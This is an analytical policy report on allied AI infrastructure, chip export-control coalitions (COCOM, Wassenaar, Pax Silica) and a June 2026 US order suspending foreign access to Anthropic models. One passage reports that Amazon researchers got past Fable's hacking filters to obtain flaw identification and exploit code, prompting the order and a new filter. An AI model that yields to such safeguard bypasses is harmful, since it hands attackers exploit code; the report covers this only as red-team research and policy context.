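Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States, despite its lead, cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone. AI data centres will probably need more than 100 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2030. By one estimate, the United States added the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. Legislators in several states have proposed blocking new data centres. Some foreign customers will also need compute nearby, because privacy laws require it or because a distant server would respond too slowly for their applications.

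The Gulf states can build quickly, but they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China. They also have close ties to Beijing, and Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centres in the region in March 2026.

Other partners could supply what the United States lacks. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Norway has capital, with a sovereign wealth fund twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main one. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. Spreading data centres across these countries would also make the network harder to disable, and voters in any one place might be less likely to feel that they were carrying the whole burden.

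The coalition would be "a loose network of partners", with no formal international structure and no need to agree on every aspect of AI policy. Members would cooperate through bilateral deals and small groups. They could speed up security reviews of one another's investments, guarantee purchases of critical minerals, and recognise one another's safety tests. The most forceful measure would be export rules that favour members. The United States would negotiate these rules with its allies in return for shared security standards at data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider Pax Silica a good first step.

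A loose network suits a field where private companies do most of the building and nobody yet knows which rules will be necessary. But it offers little protection against the dangers its own advocates identify, including tariffs on allies and "capricious diplomacy". For example, a Canadian utility that builds a power line for American chips has no remedy if Washington later sends the chips elsewhere.

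Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare the influence hosts could have to that of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would be enough to do real harm if its hosts could credibly take it offline. The loose design is least convincing here. OPEC's members own their oil and have a formal organisation in which to agree on production. A group that neither owned the compute nor had such an organisation would struggle to make the threat believable.

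### How fast a stake shrinks

A single-digit share is also hard to keep. Suppose a member supplies 10 percent of the compute in a common pool and then adds nothing. If the pool grows by a fraction g each year, then:

share after t years = initial share / (1 + g)^t

If the pool doubles every year, g is 1, and after three years the member's share falls from 10% to 10% / 2³, or 1.25%. The member still has all its original chips, but the others have bought more.

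Doubling is a cautious assumption. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, down from roughly six times in 2023. This figure covers new sales, not the total stock, but the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate if sales growth holds steady and few chips retire. Stanford HAI found that the total stock had grown faster, at 3.3 times a year since 2022.

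AI agents need fast memory and fast links between chips as well as raw computing power, so measuring computing power alone may understate the problem for an ally that wants to run them. Using a measure that includes memory and links, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

| Annual growth of the pool | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
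| 2 times (illustration) | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 2.5 times (new chip sales) | 4% | 1.6% | 0.64% |
| 3.3 times (total stock since 2022) | 3.0% | 0.92% | 0.28% |
| 4.6 times (capacity to run agents) | 2.2% | 0.47% | 0.10% |

Keeping a constant share of the pool is expensive, because a member must keep buying chips as long as the pool grows. If the pool grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a member that starts with 10 percent, or 100,000 H100-equivalents, needs 250,000 after one year and about 1.6 million after three to keep that share. Its spending can rise more slowly than its compute because newer chips do more work per dollar.

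A single site falls behind even faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site that opened as the world's largest would have about 3 percent of the largest site's capacity three years later.

A member's share of compute, and its influence in the alliance, could shrink even while its old chips earned a good income. CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, because demand had grown faster than supply.

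An agreement that fixed members' votes by their initial compute contributions would therefore soon be badly out of date. Members could instead promise to expand their compute at a given rate. They could also contribute things that last longer, such as a grid connection, an approved site or a supply of lithography machines.

### Limits of compute as leverage

Compute gives less leverage if other countries can get good AI with little of it, and developers keep finding ways to do this. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, but Stanford HAI reports that it achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers chose and cleaned their training data more carefully.

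So far, developers have used such savings to do more with their chips. CNAS found that demand for compute had outpaced the gains in efficiency, and the high price of renting old chips supports this. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that total compute remains a major American advantage even as Chinese models catch up on benchmarks. A country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model. Efficiency gains therefore weaken controls most when a rival wants a fixed capability, such as recognising a submarine by its sound, and less when it wants to run thousands of AI agents at once.

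Distillation is another way around a compute shortage. A developer sends a frontier model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the cost of working out how to produce them. American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Rhodium Group calls distillation, chip smuggling and renting foreign cloud services partial solutions. A developer that uses distillation still needs chips to train and run its own model, and leading Chinese developers still name compute as a core constraint. The developer also needs continued access to the model it is copying. The supplier can restrict that access, but stricter checks on customers would inconvenience allies too.

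Open-weight models are a bigger problem for a supplier that wants leverage over its allies, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot take them back. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, briefly led one prominent ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. He argues that every time Washington tightens its chip controls, it strengthens the case for using Chinese models.

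Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average, so an ally that lost access to American models could switch to a fairly recent open-weight replacement. The gap would hardly matter for translating documents or planning deliveries, but it could matter a great deal in cyber-defence if an attacker had the newest model. The ally would also need enough chips to run the replacement, and its defence ministry might not want to rely on a Chinese system. Open weights therefore weaken a supplier's threat to cut off access, but the supplier keeps some influence over how soon an ally gets new capabilities and how widely it can use them.

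Hosting chips does not necessarily give an ally control of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so one American company may own a data centre in an allied country while another is its main customer.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that a host may still depend on foreigners for chips, models and updates, but argue that it gains some bargaining power because it can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its own soil. The host can mostly use this power to block others' work, for example by cutting off the electricity. It cannot easily make someone else's chips run its own work in a crisis. If it bought the chips outright, it could decide what ran on them, but it would probably want to replace them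 after about four years and would have to order the new ones from much the same few suppliers.

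## Coalitions that control the supply of AI chips

A host that replaces its chips every four years has to buy them from firms in a few countries, and those countries could agree whom to refuse. Members of such a supply coalition agree which goods are sensitive, align their national export controls, favour one another in trade, and stop buyers from passing the goods on to excluded states.

### How one member can undo the work of the rest

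The damage from a defection depends on whether other members sell the same thing. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so the Netherlands can keep those machines from China whatever other countries do. But American and Japanese firms both make machines that etch circuits into wafers. If the United States bans their sale to China and Japan doesn't, a Chinese factory can buy from a Japanese firm. The American firm then loses the order, and its lobbyists have a good argument for lifting the ban.

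Finished chips are harder to control because any member can become a smuggling route. Suppose ten countries inspect chip shipments. Nine of them each catch 90 percent of the smuggled chips that pass through them, and the tenth catches 10 percent. If smugglers spread their shipments evenly, the coalition would catch 82 percent of the chips. Once smugglers learn to send everything through the tenth country, the coalition would catch only 10 percent.

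### COCOM

The United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, made up of Japan, Australia and every NATO country of the time except Iceland.

COCOM rested on an informal understanding between governments rather than a treaty, and had a small staff in Paris. Members kept three common lists, for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and issued its own licences. A company that evaded the controls broke national law, such as Japan's or Norway's, and COCOM itself could not punish anyone.

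Members decided by unanimity, so a government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed every other member to agree to an exception. For less sensitive items, it could approve the sale itself and inform the others. The exceptions kept members with large export industries in the system, but they also caused resentment. In the 1970s the United States, which usually argued for strict controls, used them heavily.

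In the best-known breach of COCOM's controls, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics firm Toshiba, shipped computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad from 1982 to 1984. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The machines could shape large propellers very precisely, which helps a submarine run quietly. Toshiba Machine got its export licences by describing the machines as simpler models that COCOM allowed. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal told COCOM about the sale in 1985, but the Japanese government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the scandal became public only in 1987.

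American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, but how much harm it did is disputed, since the submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol in protest, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years, and barred the parent company from federal contracts for the same period. Japan and Norway tightened their laws.

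COCOM's unanimity rule could not prevent any of this, because neither government had asked for an exception. The threat of losing American customers deterred later companies because the American market was worth far more than the Soviet one.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

COCOM closed in 1994 and was succeeded in 1996 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia. Wassenaar also keeps common lists, but each government decides its own sales and no other member can block them. Members tell one another about certain sales and refusals. If the United States refuses to sell a listed machine, another member can sell the buyer an equivalent one and report it afterwards.

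Changing the Wassenaar lists still takes consensus, so one member can block a new control, whereas under COCOM one member could block a sale. Russia obstructed updates after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and some members began to adopt matching controls outside the arrangement as a result. In September 2024 the United States gave countries a reason to align by waiving some licences for those that had put equivalent controls on quantum computers and certain chipmaking tools.

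### Chipmaking equipment

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on its own in October 2022, then asked Japan and the Netherlands to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Dutch began requiring export licenses for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September.

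In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, added more equipment to its export controls, apparently to match those of Japan and the Netherlands, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

The United States can also apply its export controls to goods made abroad. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, a machine made in South Korea may need an American licence because its maker used American technology, even if the machine never enters the United States. BIS extended this power over chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024). The rule exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not those from South Korea, Singapore or Israel. Governments could therefore keep control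 over their own exporters by adopting rules that the United States accepted.

That bargain is now under strain. According to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), Congress is adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would further restrict sales and servicing of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines in China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it. ASML, a Dutch firm, would lose sales because of a law on which the Dutch government had no vote.

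### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to set the terms for the whole world's access to AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips largely without limit.
- Most other countries had national allocations, by default about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, though approved data-centre companies could get more.
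- China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes faced a near-total ban.

The tiers did not match America's alliances. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and the Baltic states, were in the second tier, along with Israel and Singapore. Poland therefore could not buy chips on the same terms as Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance.

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS said the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries, but it didn't say what would replace them.

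Some exporters seem to have thought this relaxed the rules more than it did. Chinese AI companies may have acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). A year after the announcement, BIS said in guidance that sales to those subsidiaries had needed a licence since 2023 and still did, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) explained.

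### Smuggling and rented chips

A smuggler needs little more than a front company. The company might order servers for a data centre in Malaysia, sign a statement that it will use them there, then relabel the boxes and ship them to China. American prosecutors can charge people they can reach, but depend on local officials for inspections and arrests. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

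A Chinese company can avoid customs by renting chips that stay in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against this, which also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more computing power than about 750 H100s to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Russia or about twenty other places. That limit is less than 1 percent of the capacity of China's Horinger site.

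The rule also covers chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need permission if it later starts to serve such customers. An exporter must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks who owns its clients, and if the data centre won't provide any, BIS presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

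BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher risk of diversion. Shipments there now need licences, except some to companies headquartered in the United States. Commerce warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Congress used the same method against Toshiba, but that targeted a company rather than a whole country.

The United States asks allies to give up Chinese customers while loosening its own limits on chip sales to China. In January 2026 it began judging licence applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). In November President Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced, as reported in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.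 An ally that complies may later see American firms win the customers it gave up.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to get friendly countries to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. In the founding declaration, as published in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend" various kinds of cooperation. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. On controls, they "understand the importance of coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies". The word "respective" leaves each government with its own control list and licences.

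The Government of Lithuania has published an even milder version. It replaces "coercive dependencies" with "excessive dependencies" and "coordinating" enforcement with "cooperation" on it, and it drops the references to "countries of concern". It is unclear when the wording changed, but a government that trades heavily with China would presumably find the softer text easier to sign.

Sources count the members differently, partly because some include guests. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that both attended without signing. The UAE, Qatar and India joined early in 2026, and a larger group followed at a summit in June.

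Pax Silica now has at least 26 signatories. After the summit, Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, but Taiwan took part without signing (TechNews, *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角*, 2026). The remaining 25 match ITIF's figure for August, and Paraguay signed in October (ABC Color, *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU*, 2026).

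The figure of 35 in some reports comes from a separate June summit text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. In it, 35 governments supported "pro-growth" regulation, easier cross-border investment and wider access to compute. They also agreed to explore exporting their AI technology together, but the statement does not cover whom they should refuse to supply.

The EU joined Pax Silica with reservations. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that the European Commission considered the declaration non-binding and insisted that it did not affect the EU's export controls or investment screening. The Commission also wanted the US to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. France had called the project an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the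 US-led chip pact*.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten of the participants went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today published in full. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. They agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. They define sensitive technology as goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks.

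The declaration's definition is a start on the first job of a supply coalition, but a list would be much more useful. A customs officer in Singapore inspecting a crate of Nvidia chips needs to know whether that model exceeds a stated level of performance. Under the declaration, Singapore could decide that the chips would give a buyer no meaningful advantage, the United States could disagree, and both would be complying.

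The signatories also resolved to create working groups. The State Department has proposed five groups, which would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and security and resilience. Delegates discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

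Taiwan and the Netherlands, which both hold important chokepoints, did not sign in San Francisco. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. It is unclear whether they did.

| Feature | COCOM | Wassenaar | Pax Silica |
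|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | No | No | No |
| Common list of controlled goods | Yes | Yes | No, only definitions |
| Members can block one another's sales | Yes, for the most sensitive goods | No | No |
| Decision rule | Unanimity | Consensus | None in the texts |
| Permanent staff | Yes, in Paris | Yes, in Vienna | None in the texts |
| Duty of mutual defence | No | No | No |

Pax Silica has no agreed list of controlled goods, and its members have no right to object to each other's sales. These gaps weaken it more than its non-binding status, which critics often complain about but which COCOM shared. Without a list or a right to object, no sale clearly breaks the rules, and members have no agreed point at which to complain about one.

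Its clearest trade benefit so far is a planned shipping platform. Helberg said the platform would speed up trusted partners' cargo through advance approval, cargo checks and AI risk assessment, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). This could help trade and curb smuggling if members share what the checks find.

Signing did not earn members better treatment under American export controls. The day after the San Francisco ceremony, BIS released its rule on rented chips, with new licence requirements for Singapore and the UAE. The rule also made chip designers headquartered in Israel ineligible for "authorized" status, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). There are exceptions for some American companies in Singapore and for approved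 parties in the UAE. Still, Washington treated companies in all three countries as possible channels for diversion just after declaring their governments "aligned partners". The concern about diversion may well be justified, but COCOM members would have debated it in committee first.

### Chips for Peace

Pax Silica asks members to be trustworthy suppliers and customers. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe wanted a chip coalition to ask for more. His 2024 essay *Chips for Peace* borrows its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting the spread of weapons. Members would make three commitments:

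- They would regulate their own frontier AI developers to reduce the risk of serious harm.
- They would share the benefits of safe AI with other countries.
- They would use their hold on the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

The commitments reinforce one another. A government that imposes costly safety tests on its developers worries that they will lose to a foreign rival that skips the tests. If the coalition keeps chips from that rival, the government can be strict with less risk to its developers. Countries without frontier developers receive benefits in return for accepting the controls, which makes them less likely to help smugglers.

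Pax Silica includes the suppliers that such a plan would need, but the AI Opportunity statement favours lighter regulation, and none of the Pax Silica texts makes the supply of chips conditional on safety tests. The United States would also have to accept the same duties as everyone else, or the plan would look like a way for American companies to keep their lead.

Under O'Keefe's plan, someone would also have to judge whether India's safety law, for example, was as strict as Japan's, and would be under pressure to approve any country that bought a lot of chips. Sharing benefits can also weaken the coalition's control, because a country that receives chips could use them to train a dangerous model or rent them to an excluded company. Giving the country only finished services, such as medical software, lowers the risk but leaves it less independent. The plan works best while chips are scarce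 and the coalition's lead is large, so members would have to agree on safety rules soon, before they have much experience of which rules work.

### Security alliance or trade policy

Some evidence supports seeing Pax Silica as an early security alliance. Helberg calls it an "economic security coalition" in a talk published by the Hudson Institute. In San Francisco, the ten governments affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which slightly resembles NATO's Article 5. Members of a supply coalition would also have a growing stake in one another's safety, because an attack on a Korean memory factory would soon halt data centres in Texas.

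But the sentence about vigilance does not commit anyone to act if a member is attacked. Of the nine governments that signed with the United States, only Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea have mutual defence treaties with it. India has avoided military alliances since independence.

The wider group is even less suited to a defence pact, because it is not choosing its members for mutual defence. Helberg said in June that Kazakhstan would join (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). Kazakhstan already belongs to a Russian-led military alliance. Canada, a NATO ally with minerals and hydropower, was outside Pax Silica when Bean wrote. The think tank CEPA finds the criteria for joining unclear.

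Much of what members say they want is commercial. Paraguay's president welcomed membership as a source of investment and jobs, soon after a deal for an American company to build a data centre in his country. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan used the phrase "America's AI alliance" for countries that would buy American chips, models and software.

History also offers little evidence that a supply group grows into a military one. COCOM's founders were already allies, and they controlled exports because they shared an enemy. The six members of the European Coal and Steel Community did try to extend their economic cooperation to defence, signing a treaty for a common army in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. Their community had a central authority that could make binding decisions about steel, which is far more than Pax Silica has for chips.

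Pax Silica is best described as trade and industrial policy with a security purpose. Its most plausible next step is a modern COCOM for a smaller core of members, including the Netherlands, with some arrangement for Taiwan. The working groups could start by writing a common list of controlled chips and machines. The United States would then have to let its partners object to American sales to China, as COCOM's members could object to American sales to the Soviet Union.

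## Guaranteeing allies access to American models and chips

The members of a modern COCOM could agree on what to withhold from outsiders and still have no guarantee of their own supply. In June 2026 the United States cut its allies off from two of the most capable American models in a single evening.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer filters and was available only to vetted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, for finding and fixing software flaws.

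At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A member of the House of Lords said in a debate published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

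Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then tested other models on the same task, and all of them, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write that code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied allies a capability that a Chinese developer already offered.

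The order was also legally novel. Foreign users only sent requests to American servers, so the models' weights never left the United States. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the government seems to have relied on the concept of a "deemed export", in which giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even if nothing crosses a border. He considers it unsettled whether existing law treats access to a model as such an export.

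In Australia, researchers, clinicians and analysts lost access to the models without warning or a backup plan, according to *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026). Australian security agencies had gained access to a preview of Mythos only about two weeks earlier, Information Age reported. The order also put on hold Anthropic's offer of access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, still had access to the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

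The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos again. On 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models. Lutnick reserved the right to impose a licence requirement again.

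### Access since July

Allies did not regain access to Mythos when the controls were lifted. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations on 8 July, when NATO's leaders promised in Ankara to adopt "powerful AI models".

The EU had to negotiate with both the White House and Anthropic (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1 (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

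In the meantime, having a second supplier helped the EU most. By July it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). ENISA also later received GPT-6 Astra before it had Mythos. However, OpenAI is subject to the same government as Anthropic, and in late June OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at Washington's request. A second American supplier therefore protects an ally when the government acts against one company, but not when it restricts all of them.

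Britain had a different kind of access, for testing models before their release, and nearly lost it. Its AI Security Institute had tested Fable and Mythos this way. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Washington backed down in October after British lobbying. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing would continue, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Testing rights let British scientists examine a model, but they don't entitle a British hospital or military headquarters to run it.

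NATO's arrangement with OpenAI, announced on 17 November, covers everyday use. NATO's computer agency, NCIA, gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, the company's programme for vetted defenders. The institutions use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (chunks of text typically somewhat shorter than a word) a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The French, German and Polish cyber agencies also have access, as does Ukraine's digital ministry.

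In its announcement, OpenAI has not promised to maintain the service in a crisis, and the company could not promise to disobey an export order. The price could also change, because subsidies can end. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that data on NATO's usage and costs would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions", according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). NATO also works with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the Slovak firm ESET, but of these only ESET is based outside the United States.

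### When withholding pays

A supplier can sincerely promise access today and still have good reason to break the promise later. It will withhold a model if its gain from doing so, B, exceeds its cost, C:

C = lost sales + retaliation + damaged trust

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the supplier would gain 5 by withholding access, but lose 2 in sales, 0.5 from retaliation and 2 from damaged trust. The total loss, C, is 4.5, so the supplier is better off withholding. If the ally also hosts American data centres and could restrict them, causing the supplier a further loss of 3, C rises to 7.5, which is more than the supplier would gain.

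This works only if the supplier believes the ally would act. If it puts the probability at p, the expected cost is:

C = 4.5 + 3p

C exceeds 5 when p is greater than one in six. An ally's threat therefore wouldn't have to be certain, or even likely, as long as the gain and the cost were close to begin with.

| Situation | B | C | Does withholding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ally hosts nothing | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |
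| The ally hosts data centres and would certainly restrict them | 5 | 7.5 | No |
| The supplier sees a 10 percent chance of restrictions | 5 | 4.8 | Yes |
| The supplier's government ignores the companies' lost sales, but restrictions are certain | 5 | 5.5 | No |
| An emergency doubles the gain, and restrictions are certain | 10 | 7.5 | Yes |

The last row is the hardest for allies because they most need a model during a war or a wave of cyberattacks, when Washington would also have the strongest reasons to keep it for itself. The fourth row matters because the government makes the decision while companies lose the sales. If officials ignore those losses, hosting deters them only if p is above 83 percent.

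The June order was unusually disruptive because Anthropic had to cut off its American customers too. If developers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could spare Americans, which would make it easier to cut off everyone else.

Raising C also helps only if officials take the time to estimate it. Reddie describes the process behind the June order as frenzied, and it isn't clear that anyone weighed the effect on allies before sending the letter.

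### Washington's reasons for holding back

American officials have serious reasons for caution. They fear that military intelligence services in China and Russia could misuse advanced models, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), and each additional user gives those services another possible route to the models. In September, an official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners. A model that finds flaws quickly is useful to an attacker until those flaws are fixed, so the first country to get it has a head start.

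The United States may also want to use its head start for offensive cyber operations. The Strategist says the National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos in such operations against foreign adversaries. It asks why a country whose companies were building superweapons would share them. An ally with the same model might find a flaw that American spies were using and report it to the manufacturer, which would then fix it for all users.

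A nationality rule is a poor way to deal with misuse, however. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out that the June order shut out a French or British defender of critical infrastructure but not an American cybercriminal. Withholding models from allies also harms American security, because the United States and its allies run much of the same software. Poland's cyber-response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment, and MikroTik released fixes that any American customer could install. ENISA and another EU team used several frontier models in a similar review, and software maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed.

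Some of the motive may be commercial or diplomatic. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* notes that governments have often used security as a cover for protecting their own industries. The June order is weak evidence of protectionism, since it took a leading American product off the US market. The later practice of giving American organisations new versions first is more consistent with it. Diplomacy already seemed to affect access before June. In May three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, while Anthropic turned down EU regulators, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*.

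*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying partners elsewhere with enough compute for less advanced work. Training at home would let the government spot dangerous capabilities early and protect them. Exports would give partners less reason to buy from China. CNAS warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage them to build other supply chains.

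The plan suits a country that mainly wants AI for schools, hospitals and businesses. It is much less useful to a country that needs the newest model to defend its networks, because extra chips can't make up for a model it isn't allowed to run. CNAS would treat Australia and Britain as trusted frontier partners, but most of NATO would need some other assurance.

The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the June order reinforced European fears that the White House is unreliable, as Brussels moved to reduce its dependence on American technology.

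### Instruments for guaranteeing access

An ally can try to bind the supplier, keep a copy of the model, or make a cut-off expensive.

| Instrument | Main protection | What the ally has after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty terms | Against pressure in ordinary disputes | Grounds for complaint |
| Notice period | Against sudden loss | Time to switch |
| Locally hosted model | Against remote shutdown | The current version, without updates |
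| Weights in escrow | Against a supplier that fails or leaves | The last version deposited, if the agent releases it |
| Investment stake | Against neglect by the company | Shares |
| Chokepoint or hosted data centres | Against a deliberate choice by the supplier's government | A way to retaliate |

A treaty can guarantee access better than a commercial contract can, because export law normally overrides contracts. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to review clauses on export controls, suspension and events beyond a party's control, which a developer would rely on to stop service without owing damages. The University of Surrey therefore recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other.

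A treaty could exempt an ally from export controls on frontier models, as the AUKUS exemption does for much military technology. But Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June. A treaty also doesn't oblige a company to keep selling a model, so the ally would need a separate agreement with each developer. Unless the treaty covers future versions, the ally's rights could end up applying only to obsolete models.

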